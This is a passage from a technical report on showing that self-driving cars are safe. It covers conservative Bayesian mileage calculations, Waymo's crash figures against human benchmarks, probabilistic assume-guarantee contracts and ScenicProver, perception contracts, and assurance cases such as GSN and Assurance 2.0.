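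Suppose the claim is that $X$ is at most $p$, where $p$ is larger than $\epsilon$, and the fleet has had $k$ deaths in $n$ miles. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior puts all its weight on two values, a good one $x_1$ with weight $\theta$ and a bad one $x_2$ with weight $1-\theta$. For a car with death rate $x$, the probability of such a record is proportional to $L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

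$$\frac{\theta\, L(x_1)}{\theta\, L(x_1) + (1-\theta)\, L(x_2)}.$$

When nobody has died, it is easy to see where the two values must be:

1. Any weight between $\epsilon$ and $p$ would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there.
2. The chance of $n$ clean miles, $(1-x)^n$, falls as $x$ rises. The worst prior puts the good value at $\epsilon$, where a good car is least likely to have produced the clean record.
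3. It puts the bad value only just above $p$, where a bad car is most likely to have had a clean record by luck.

Setting the confidence equal to $c$ and solving for the number of miles gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\dfrac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}} \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}.$$

For the RAND target, $p$ is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ and $c$ is 0.95. If the developers aim for a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate, $p - \epsilon$ is about $1.079 \times 10^{-8}$.

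| Confidence before the road test, $\theta$ | Number inside the logarithm | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 171 | 476 million |
| 0.5 | 19 | 273 million |
| 0.9 | 2.11 | 69 million |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly the RAND mileage. A more confident assessor needs a quarter of it, and a more sceptical one needs much more.

Suppose that out of 1,000 car designs, 900 meet the goal and 100 are slightly worse than human drivers. After 69 million miles each, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones would still have a clean record. The road test is not very demanding, since nearly half of the bad designs pass it, and it raises the share of good designs only from 90% to 95%.

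The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many miles are driven without a death, because the assessor never stated any belief about death rates below that goal.

#### What could justify the prior

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with earlier systems that passed similar verification and counting how many turned out to have no dangerous faults. They place most hope in simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. Simulated driving without failures would add some confidence.

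Getting from there to 90% is hard. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all of its $n$ previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes. A success here means a car whose death rate is one-hundredth of the rate for human drivers. No developer can show eight such cars, and by the zero-failure bound, confirming even one would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

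A verified safety subsystem is a better reason for a strong prior, but it covers only the dangers it can detect. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how to justify such priors.

#### After a death

Under the theorem, one death raises the requirement for the assessor who started at 90% from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Classical statistics requires 435 million miles after one death.

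This happens because the worst prior changes with the evidence. Before any deaths, it was one in which good cars only just meet the goal. After a death, it is one in which good cars are almost perfect, with a death rate at the floor $p_l$, which Zhao and colleagues set at $10^{-15}$ per mile. Such a car would practically never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car is one of the bad ones. The choice of floor hardly seemed to matter before the death, but now it changes the required driving by hundreds of millions of miles. If the assessor could justify a floor 1,000 times higher, about 920 million miles would be enough.

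A company that attributes a death to bad luck and asks to continue testing can use this calculation to find out how much more driving it needs. Zhao and colleagues assume that nothing points to a design fault. If there is a fault, the company has to fix it, and the repaired car is a new system.

### When the record lacks detail

The calculation so far treats every failure alike. Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when a record shows that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Their example is a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned move or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening without cause.

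An assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor fails in no more than about one decision in 9 billion, and needs 95% confidence in a weaker bound. As long as there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. Suppose the monitor then fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore the assessor's confidence depends heavily on what the assessor knows:

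| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| There was one failure of an unrecorded kind | About 10 billion |
| The kind of failure, and that each kind has a probability of at least $10^{-15}$ | About 10 trillion |
| The kind of failure, but only a minimum for the two kinds together | No number is enough |

A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at 25 mph, with each vehicle making ten such decisions a second, would need less than two weeks in the first case and about 33 years in the second.

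A more detailed record can make the assessor less confident. The assessor in the last row cannot rule out that good monitors sometimes miss a danger but never intervene without cause. If so, a single needless intervention proves that this monitor is not a good one. If the record shows only "one failure", it could have been a missed danger, and the monitor might still be good. An assessor who has only the vague record and uses the worst prior for it gets a far too optimistic result while believing it is cautious.

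When failures are unlabelled, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keep the lowest confidence. Two unlabelled failures could be two misses, two needless interventions, or one of each. Recording the type of each failure is better, but sometimes difficult. If a car brakes and no collision follows, nobody saw what would have happened without braking. Engineers have to reconstruct it in simulation, and the answer depends on how accurate the simulation is.

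A prior that is cautious for one claim can be optimistic for another. Zhao and colleagues show that this happens when an assessor uses the worst prior for an upper limit on the failure rate to calculate the expected failure rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) therefore derives a separate worst case for the probability that software will handle its next $m$ demands without failing.

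#### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations assume that each mile or decision is independent. Suppose a car is dangerous only in ice storms, which hit its city one winter in five. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles there over two winters and still have a 64% chance of never encountering an ice storm, in which case its clean record would not show whether the car is safe in one.

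Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative method to an assessor who has doubts about independence. They find that if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, a growing clean record eventually lowers that confidence, because a very long run without failures starts to look more like the result of easy conditions than of a reliable car. Settling which explanation is right would take miles in different conditions, such as a winter with an ice storm.

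### New software and new cities

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the car and its driving conditions don't change. Real fleets receive new software and move to new cities, so assessors have to decide how much weight to give miles driven before those changes.

Zhao and colleagues treat both changes in the same way. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was just enough for the claim in the earlier example. The assessor has confidence $\phi$ that version B is no worse than A. To make the same claim for version B, the fleet must drive further:

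| Confidence that B is no worse than A, $\phi$ | Extra miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 170 million |

Even a 1% doubt requires 19 million miles. With a 20% doubt, version B needs more miles than version A did. Ignoring A and starting again would take only 69 million miles if the assessor had 90% confidence in B's own design, but in this calculation the assessor's only reason to trust B is its resemblance to A.

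If there is any doubt about how closely version B resembles version A, driving more miles with A helps only up to a point. An extremely long clean record suggests that A is close to perfect. The worst-case prior then puts increasing weight on the possibility that A was exceptionally good and B is not, so B needs more testing of its own.

Zhao and colleagues reject steady improvement across updates as evidence that a car is safe, even if human safety drivers have to take over less and less often. Safety drivers sometimes take over when they don't need to, and sometimes fail to notice a danger. They may also pay less attention as the car improves, which lowers the number of takeovers without making anyone safer. And even if takeovers have fallen over 50 updates, the 51st could make the car worse, and the trend would not reveal this until failures began to occur.

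### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has by far the best-documented record of driverless operation. EVwire reports the company's figures for more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected of human drivers on the same roads. The counts are derived from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple calculation that assumes the human rate is exact and the crashes are independent.

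| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 862 | About 155 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment | About 373 | About 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | About 48 | About 3 | 94% | 82–99% |

Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and the difference has lasted as mileage has grown. In a Waymo study of the first 7.14 million driverless miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. That was only about three crashes where human drivers would have had 20, so luck could have played a part. The reduction is still above 80% after 30 times as many miles. An earlier copy of Waymo's safety results page also shows 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and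 82% fewer with motorcyclists.

#### The choice of benchmark

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human rates are harder to establish. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 study in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, is typical in dividing police-reported crashes by each state's estimate of the miles people drive. (The study covers 56.7 million Waymo miles.)

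The result depends heavily on which roads the benchmark covers. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, excluding motorways, which is the right comparison for a city taxi. In the latest figures, the human rate is about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.7 for Waymo. The national rate that Kalra and Paddock use would be an unfair benchmark, because it counts injured people instead of vehicles in crashes and includes many miles on motorways and quiet rural roads. It is only 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, which would leave Waymo with almost no advantage. The gap between the two benchmarks is almost as large as the gap between Waymo and human drivers, so anyone who quotes the 82% reduction should also say which roads it refers to.

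People often don't report minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report even slight contacts. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that doubles the human crash rate, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, to allow for unreported crashes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, instead adjusted the count for self-driving cars. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, they judged which of 736 self-driving car crashes a person would probably have reported to the police, and only 22% qualified. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles. Airbag deployments are a better measure than all crashes because nobody has to judge whether they were serious enough to report.

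The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so someone deciding between a robotaxi and a sober, careful driver might want a stricter benchmark. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Reducing the expected number of serious crashes by 41% would lower it from 48 to about 28, still far more than Waymo's three.

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo. The IIHS researchers are independent, but they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies' mileage was not available. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Waymo publishes its data and methods, so outsiders can test other benchmarks. For injury crashes, the estimated human rate would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference.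 An error that large is hard to explain by under-reporting or a poor choice of streets within the same cities.

#### What the record can settle so far

Waymo's fleet as a whole has had fewer injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious crashes than average human drivers in the same cities. There have been enough injury crashes and airbag deployments to measure the difference fairly precisely. The reduction in serious crashes is large, but three crashes are too few to distinguish an 85% reduction from a 98% reduction.

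Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's fleet causes fewer of them than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. A fleet that was no safer would have a 9% chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would not establish with 95% confidence that the fleet was safer. Inferring that deaths have fallen as much as injuries requires assuming that Waymo's crashes resemble human crashes, but a car that rarely speeds and occasionally fails to recognise something may crash in different ways.

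The same limit applies to serious crashes in individual cities. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo as saying that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles it drove in Atlanta, and that Waymo had none. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same result. To show a difference, Waymo would need to drive about two and a half times as many miles there, still without a serious crash.

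The 220 million miles also combine many software versions, so they describe the fleet's history better than they describe the current version. In four weeks, Waymo drives about 16 million miles and, at its average rate, has about 11 injury crashes. If an update doubled that rate, the expected number would be about 23, and the company would probably notice within the month. If an update doubled the rate of serious crashes, the expected number in four weeks would rise from about 0.2 to 0.4, and there would most likely still be none.

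## Combining proofs, tests and assumptions into one claim

A carmaker rarely has one piece of evidence that covers the whole car. It may have a proof for the braking software, simulations of the perception system and a supplier's data on the brakes. To combine them, engineers need to express the findings in the same form, check that together they imply the end-to-end specification, and work out the probability and confidence of the combined claim.

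### Contracts between components

An assume-guarantee contract is a component specification with two parts: an assumption $A$ about the component's surroundings and a guarantee $G$ about its behaviour. A laser sensor's contract might assume that there is no rain or snow, and guarantee that the measured distance is within 0.1 metres of the true one. A trace $\tau$ satisfies the contract if

$$\tau \models (A \Rightarrow G).$$

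A component satisfies its contract whenever the contract's assumption is false, so a sensor whose contract assumes no rain satisfies it in rain whatever it measures. A component can therefore have a high probability of satisfying its contract and still often fail when the assumption holds. If the assumption holds in only 1% of runs and the component fails in half of those, it still satisfies its contract in 99.5% of all runs.

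Vin and colleagues give each of the three components of their braking car a contract:

| Component | Guarantee | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The estimated gap is always within 0.1 m of the true gap | Supplier guarantees, a proof and simulations |
| Control | If the estimated gap is no more than 0.1 m above a danger threshold, the car brakes fully | A proof |
| Brakes | Under full braking, the car loses a fixed amount of speed at each time step until it stops | An assumption |

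Composition joins contracts for different components into a contract for the larger system. A trace satisfies the composition only if it satisfies every contract in it. Together, the guarantees here imply that when the true gap reaches the danger threshold, the estimate is at most 0.1 metres above it, so the control system brakes fully and the car slows down.

The regulator requires a minimum gap, but none of the three contracts includes one. Refinement connects the contracts to that requirement. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much, which *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) describes as "relaxing assumptions and reinforcing guarantees". For example, a contract for a brake that works in any weather refines one for a brake that works only on dry roads. Every trace that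 satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one, so a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the stronger contract also holds for the weaker one.

Vin and colleagues proved in the proof language Lean that the composition of their contracts refines the requirement "the gap is always more than 5 metres". The requirement applies only under the assumptions that the car starts from rest with a large enough gap and that both cars stay within set limits on speed and acceleration. Runs that break those limits count as successes.

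The rules for combining contracts could contain mistakes too. *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, 2021) therefore uses the proof assistant Coq to check the main theorems of a general contract theory.

### Putting the evidence in one form

ScenicProver, a tool Vin and colleagues built on Scenic, represents each piece of evidence as a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a contract holds, with confidence $c$.

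- A proof that passes the checker gives $p = 1$, and a proof that fails gives $p = 0$. The confidence is 1 if the checker is correct.
- Tests give a Clopper-Pearson lower bound, at whatever confidence the engineer chooses. ScenicProver fixes the number of tests or the time budget in advance, which avoids the problem of stopping when the results look good.
- For an assumption, the engineer enters a probability and a confidence, and the tool accepts them as stated.

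Assumptions let engineers lay out the whole argument before they have all the evidence. But a guess can then enter the calculation as the same number as a measurement. The tool's output labels each piece as proved, tested or assumed, so readers can at least tell them apart.

### Joining two contracts

Suppose one contract holds with a probability of at least $p_1$ and another with at least $p_2$. They fail with probabilities of at most $1-p_1$ and $1-p_2$. The probability that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of these, so

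$$P(\text{both hold}) \ge 1 - (1-p_1) - (1-p_2) = p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

This works regardless of how the failures are related. If the two lower bounds come from independent evidence, both are correct with probability at least $c_1c_2$, so the combined claim has confidence $c_1c_2$.

Adding a proved component costs nothing, since $p + 1 - 1 = p$. Each component with a probability below 1 subtracts its whole failure allowance:

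| Bound for each component | 2 components | 10 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% |

Confidence falls as well. Ten bounds at 95% confidence give a combined confidence of only about 60%, while ten at 99.9% give about 99%.

If engineers have only tests, splitting the system can greatly increase the number they need. To show with 95% confidence that a car succeeds in 99.999% of runs, they need about 300,000 whole-system runs without a failure. If they divide the car into ten components and split both the allowed failure rate and the 5% chance of error equally among them, each component needs about 5.3 million failure-free runs. Splitting makes sense when engineers can prove some of the contracts, test components much more cheaply than the whole car, or reuse evidence that others have already collected.

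When only the components' separate failure probabilities are known, their sum is the tightest possible upper bound on the system's failure probability. Suppose ten components each fail in 1% of runs. If they never fail in the same run, the system works in exactly 90% of runs. If their failures are independent, it works in about 90.4%, and if all ten always fail together, it works in 99%.

Engineers who know how the failures overlap can do better. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, recommend the chain rule for safety checks that follow one another, in their case around an AI agent:

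$$P(\text{all hold}) = P(G_1)\,P(G_2 \mid G_1)\,P(G_3 \mid G_1, G_2).$$

This is exact, but it requires measuring each guarantee in runs where all the earlier ones held. They also give a simpler formula as a lower bound, which adds back the probability of each pair of checks failing together. With three checks, the result can be too high. If all three fail only in the same 1% of runs, the formula gives 100% when the true figure is 99%.

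### Proving one part and testing the rest

Both a proof and tests support the perception contract in the braking example. The car takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. The radar's supplier guarantees its accuracy when the vehicle ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, the laser sensor's supplier guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow, and the camera has no guarantee.

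If the vehicle ahead is wide enough and the weather is clear, two of the three readings are within 0.1 metres of the truth. The median is then also within 0.1 metres of the truth, whatever the camera's reading is. Vin and colleagues proved this, so they needed no evidence about the camera in these conditions.

For all other conditions they ran simulations. They then joined the two results with a new operation called weak merge. If the first contract's assumption $A_1$ holds with probability $P(A_1)$, the merged contract holds with a probability of at least

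$$p_1\,P(A_1) + p_2\,\big(1 - P(A_1)\big).$$

This is an average weighted by how often each set of conditions occurs, so it avoids the loss from adding up failure allowances. But the merged contract ensures only that one of the two guarantees holds. If one contract guaranteed an error below 0.1 metres and the other an error below 0.5 metres, the merged contract would guarantee only an error below 0.5 metres. In the braking example, both guarantees are the same, so merging the contracts does not weaken the guarantee.

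ScenicProver draws starting conditions at random. If the proof covers them, the tool counts the run as a success without simulating it. Otherwise it runs the simulation. This saves time only if the tool can check the assumption from the starting conditions, as it can with the weather and the width of the vehicle ahead.

### The braking car and the drone

Vin and colleagues tried the method on the braking car and on a drone that must make progress while staying more than 1 metre from a wall and the floor. The drone estimates its position both by satellite navigation and with a camera combined with motion sensors. Its software uses the more cautious estimate and stops the drone from getting closer to the wall or floor when the estimated clearance falls to 3.2 metres. The researchers proved contracts for this software, and assumed that the position sensors and the drone's response to commands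 stay within stated error limits when reception is good and the wind is moderate. They wrote the braking proofs by hand, while an AI programming agent wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes.

Each analysis had eight hours for simulation:

| | Braking car | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conditions that needed no simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Failures in simulated runs, with weak merge | 197 of 3,643 | 0 of 1,738 |
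| Failures in simulated runs, baseline | 220 of 3,594 | 0 of 1,752 |
| Lower bound with weak merge | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Lower bound for the baseline | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Neither analysis of the drone found a failure, so each bound depends only on how many runs count as successes. Weak merge counted some runs as successes without having to simulate them, which gave it 3,718 successes instead of 1,752 and halved the upper bound on the failure rate. After four hours, its lower bound on the success rate was already 99.64%, higher than whole-system testing reached in eight.

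#### What limits the braking result

Vin and colleagues assumed, at 99.9% confidence, that the brakes satisfy their contract in at least 99% of runs. The perception bound was 95.59%, at the same confidence. The proved contracts cost nothing, so the final bound is

$$0.9559 + 0.99 - 1 = 0.9459.$$

Even if perception were known to be perfect, the result would be only 99%, so more perception testing cannot raise it above that. About 690 braking runs without a failure would support the assumed 99%, and raising it to 99.9% would take about 6,900.

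Perception is currently the tighter limit. About 3.6% of the runs that count towards its bound were failures, so even unlimited testing at the same failure rate would raise the final bound only to about 95.4%. To raise it further, the engineers would have to improve the perception system or relax its contract. The contract is strict, because a single reading off by 11 centimetres makes the run a failure, even if the car never gets too close to the vehicle ahead.

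The baseline has the same weakness. Vin and colleagues describe it as testing the system as a single block, but the detailed results for the car show that they tested only perception and then subtracted the same 1% for the brakes. A true whole-system test would count only the runs in which the gap fell to 5 metres or less, and might well have given a higher figure than either analysis.

#### Where the three-point gain came from

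The failure counts for the braking car also raise a question about the supplier guarantees. If perception never fails in the proved conditions, only runs outside those conditions can fail. Of those runs, 5.4% failed, which is equivalent to about 3.6% of all runs. The baseline sampled all conditions from the same Scenic program, so it should have had about 128 failures in 3,594 runs. It had 220, far more than chance would explain.

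The simulated sensors may sometimes have broken their guarantees in conditions where the proof relied on them, or the two sets of simulations may have differed in some other way. Either way, most of the improvement from 91.55% to 94.59% comes from this discrepancy. Weak merge can shrink the margin for an unlucky sample but cannot make the same perception system fail less often. With 128 failures, the baseline would have reached about 94.4%, leaving a gain of roughly 0.2 percentage points.

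This shows why engineers should run at least some tests in the part they have "proved" if the proof depends on someone else's guarantee, although it doesn't make the rule for weak merge unsound.

### When the evidence is not independent

ScenicProver multiplies confidences because it assumes that all the evidence is independent. For example, an unlucky sample of perception tests must not make an unlucky sample of brake tests more likely. Engineers can easily violate this assumption, such as by testing two contracts with the same simulations to save time.

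The independence assumption isn't needed. By the same argument as for probabilities, two bounds with confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both correct with a confidence of at least $c_1 + c_2 - 1$. For two bounds at 99.9%, this gives 99.8%, practically the same as multiplying. The difference matters more for weak evidence. Ten bounds at 95% give 50% instead of 60%.

A shared mistake is more serious. Suppose engineers test both perception and braking in a simulator that makes wet roads too grippy. Both results could be wrong for the same reason, and neither formula allows for this. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator is badly wrong, being 99.8% confident about the real car makes little sense.

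Shared causes of failure also make backup components less effective. Suppose three distance sensors each fail in 5% of runs. If the failures are independent, two or more sensors fail together in about 0.7% of runs, so the median reading is usually safe. If heavy rain disables the laser and the camera at the same time, that rate could be close to 5%. Vin and colleagues avoid this problem in the conditions they simulate by testing the output of the whole perception system, not each sensor separately. This is a good reason to put components that are likely to fail together under the same contract.

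#### Probabilities from different runs

The rule for joining contracts requires both probabilities to refer to the same distribution of runs. If a supplier measured 99% on a dry test track, an engineer who uses that figure for a rainy city may get an invalid bound.

This also limits how much evidence still applies after a software update. Vin and colleagues argue that engineers have to test or verify only the components that changed. That is true of a proof that covers every possible trace. But a new controller that follows other cars more closely changes what the camera sees, so test results for the unchanged perception system may no longer apply.

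Peper and colleagues face a related problem when they check whether their model of a system still fits in a new environment. They calculate a confidence for each region of the system's states and then have to combine these into one figure. They recommend the median because the lowest confidence is very sensitive to regions with little data. But the median can be high while the model fits poorly in nearly half the regions. Even the lowest confidence can be too high as an overall figure. If the model has an independent 99% chance of fitting in each of 100 regions, the chance that it fits in all of them is 37%.

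#### How far to trust the suppliers

The drone's bound rises from 99.61% to 99.81% because Vin and colleagues assume that nothing goes wrong in 53% of conditions. This gain would disappear if the assumed limits on sensor errors and flight behaviour failed to keep the drone safe in more than about 0.4% of runs under those conditions. Showing by simulation that the failure rate is lower would take about 1,800 runs without a failure, nearly as many as the method saved.

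Supplier guarantees are therefore most valuable when the supplier has already done the testing and many customers can use the results, because a carmaker that has to repeat the tests gains little.

Vin and colleagues say both examples are simplified, and they leave a larger industrial case for later. In the braking example, the "camera" output is the true distance plus a small random error, so the tests did not include a neural network. The example shows that the arithmetic and the proofs work together, but provides no evidence about a real camera system.

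### Perception contracts

The braking example allows perception the same error of 0.1 metres everywhere. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, let the permitted error depend on the situation. A perception contract gives, for each true state $x$, a set $M(x)$ of estimates that the rest of the system can safely act on. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes such a contract as a map from states to sets of outputs. The contract has to meet two conditions:

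1. In the chosen environment, the perception system's output is always in $M(x)$.
2. If the system starts in a safe set of states and acts on any estimate in $M(x)$, it stays in that set.

Suppose a car must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. At each step it steers back by half its estimated offset $\hat{x}$, so its next position is $x - \hat{x}/2$. The safe estimates are those that keep this between −1 and 1:

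$$M(x) = \{\hat{x} : 2x - 2 \le \hat{x} \le 2x + 2\}.$$

In the centre, the estimate can be wrong by 2 metres in either direction. At the right-hand edge, where $x = 1$, it can place the car up to 3 metres too far right but only 1 metre too far left. Engineers can prove the second condition with ordinary algebra, without knowing anything about the network.

For realistic controllers, the contract is too complicated to write by hand, so Astorga and colleagues learn it from images for which they know the true position. A decision-tree program generates a formula that allows all the network's estimates on those images, and a verification program searches for an estimate that the formula allows but that would make the system unsafe. If it finds one, the decision-tree program generates another formula. The researchers did this for a lane-following vehicle and a farm robot that drives between rows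 of crops.

Nobody can prove the first condition without a formula for the possible images, so engineers have to test it on new images. The lower bound from those tests, together with a proof of the second condition, gives a bound for the whole system in the tested environment.

Checking a perception contract can also reveal dangers that a test drive would miss. If a car misjudges its position on a dry road, it may stay in its lane anyway, and the drive counts as a success. The same mistake may violate the contract because it would be dangerous at a higher speed or on a wet road.

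If the network's errors are too large for any safe contract, engineers can restrict the conditions in which the system operates. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) looks for the conditions in which an aircraft can land safely by camera and a drone can fly through a series of gates. The method can also identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. Later work by Li, Ji and colleagues extends the idea from staying within a safe set to converging on a desired state.

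A car in use has only an estimate of its position, so it can't check a perception contract directly. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) presents a method that starts from the estimate and learns how large the error could be. The controller can then leave a wider margin when the estimate is less reliable.

### Probabilities inside the contract

ScenicProver's contracts are either true or false for each run, and the probability describes how often they are true. Other theories put probabilities in the contract itself. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) allows some inputs to follow a known distribution and others to take any permitted value. A carmaker could use the first kind of input for random sensor faults and the second for other drivers' behaviour, whose probabilities it may not know.

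*A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*, by Hampus and Nyberg, covers specifications that limit probabilities, such as one requiring the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours to be less than 0.05. Such a specification cannot be true or false for a single run. The paper provides rules for proving that specifications for the parts imply one for the whole, including when time and the system's state vary continuously. It also uses automatic emergency braking as an example. The rules suit a designer who has to divide a failure allowance among suppliers before any parts exist. ScenicProver is more useful once there is something to test, because it includes the step from test results to a bound.

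Neither approach describes how to revise a contract as a fleet gathers experience. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for individual learned components. It keeps a separate assessment of each guarantee for each type of situation, such as a particular combination of weather and road, and updates these assessments with field data. In principle, the assessment of a perception system could serve as evidence for the assumptions of the planner that uses its output. However, the paper evaluates only single components and leaves the combination of several contracts to future work.

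## Assurance cases and what standards ask for

Suppose a carmaker concludes from its combined evidence, with 95% confidence, that its car keeps a gap of 5 metres in at least 98.8% of runs. A regulator can still question the assumptions behind this calculation: that 5 metres is enough, that the simulated city resembles the real one, and that the tested software is the software on the road. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who warned that mathematics can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is useful.

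According to Rushby (2016), several aircraft incidents had resulted from faults in software requirements, but none from mistakes in implementing the software.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a report in NASA's archive, explains that conventional standards essentially specify only which evidence to produce. The main novelty of an assurance case is that developers must also write down why the evidence supports the claim.

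### A small case for the braking car

The claim people care about is usually too vague to test, so engineers replace it with a precise one and divide that into sub-claims until evidence can support each of them directly. This example uses the 5,300 simulated runs and 300 paired tests from the discussion of simulation. (ScenicProver can generate a case like this from its contracts.)

| Part of the case | Content | Support |
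|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The car is acceptably unlikely to hit a braking vehicle ahead | The precise claim and the side-claim |
| Context | Software version 4.2, city streets, up to 30 km/h, sun or rain | |
| Precise claim | The car keeps a gap of at least 5 m in at least 98.8% of runs, at 95% confidence | Sub-claims A to D |
| Side-claim | A car that meets the precise claim is acceptably safe | Hazard analysis, crash data |
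| Sub-claim A | The simulated situations match those in the city | Weather records, traffic recordings |
| Sub-claim B | The car fails in under 0.1% of simulated runs | 5,300 random runs, no failures |
| Sub-claim C | The car passes in simulation but fails on the road in under 1.03% of runs | 300 paired tests, no such case |
| Sub-claim D | The tested software is the installed software | Comparison of the files |

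The side-claim justifies the step from the precise claim to the top claim, and here it is probably the weakest part. A car that comes too close in 1.2% of runs and makes ten runs a day does so about once every eight days. A reviewer might accept that for a prototype with a safety driver, but not for a robotaxi.

A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. Suppose a reviewer notices that all 300 paired tests took place in dry weather, although the context includes rain. The car might pass every wet run in simulation and fail every one on the road. If one run in ten is wet, the evidence supports a success rate of only about 89%.

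The engineers can answer this defeater by repeating the paired tests in weather that matches the city's, or by removing rain from the context and keeping the car off wet roads. Repeating the tests may not work. If one of 300 new tests passes in simulation but fails on the road, the evidence supports only about 98.3%, so the engineers have to weaken the claim or repair the car and start again.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between defeaters that undercut a claim and those that rebut it. The lack of tests on wet roads undercuts sub-claim C, because it weakens the support for C without showing that C is false. Frequent failures on wet roads would rebut C.

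Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote argument templates for autonomous systems with learned components, for the British defence laboratory Dstl. They held workshops at which outside experts looked for defeaters. They also suggest writing a counter-case, which argues that the claim is false. Its author has to look for evidence that the developers had no reason to collect.

### Goal Structuring Notation

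A real case can contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw it as a tree. Researchers at the University of York developed the best-known notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in the 1990s. Rectangles contain claims, called goals; parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal divides into smaller ones; circles contain evidence; and rounded boxes contain context. In the braking case, the precise claim would be a goal, and the strategy below it might be "add the failure rate in simulation to the rate of failures that simulation misses".

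A diagram makes it easy to see when a claim has no evidence under it, but not when the evidence is irrelevant. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft, warns of a "false comfort in complexity" in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* and describes GSN diagrams that were yards long. He was also concerned that people who put "the system is safe" at the top of a tree are tempted to work backwards from that answer.

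### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

Assurance 2.0 is Bloomfield and Rushby's attempt to make such arguments stricter. In many assurance cases, the sub-claims only suggest that the claim above them is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if its sub-claims and side-claim are. For example, an argument that the car is safe because it handles each known hazard needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete. Nobody can be sure of that on a public road, but stating it explicitly lets a reviewer challenge it.

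An assurance case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning its authors are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts can stay in the case as residual doubts if someone has examined them and accepted the risk. For example, the doubt that a camera may fail in a sandstorm might be acceptable for a system used in Oslo, where sandstorms are not expected.

#### Weighing the evidence

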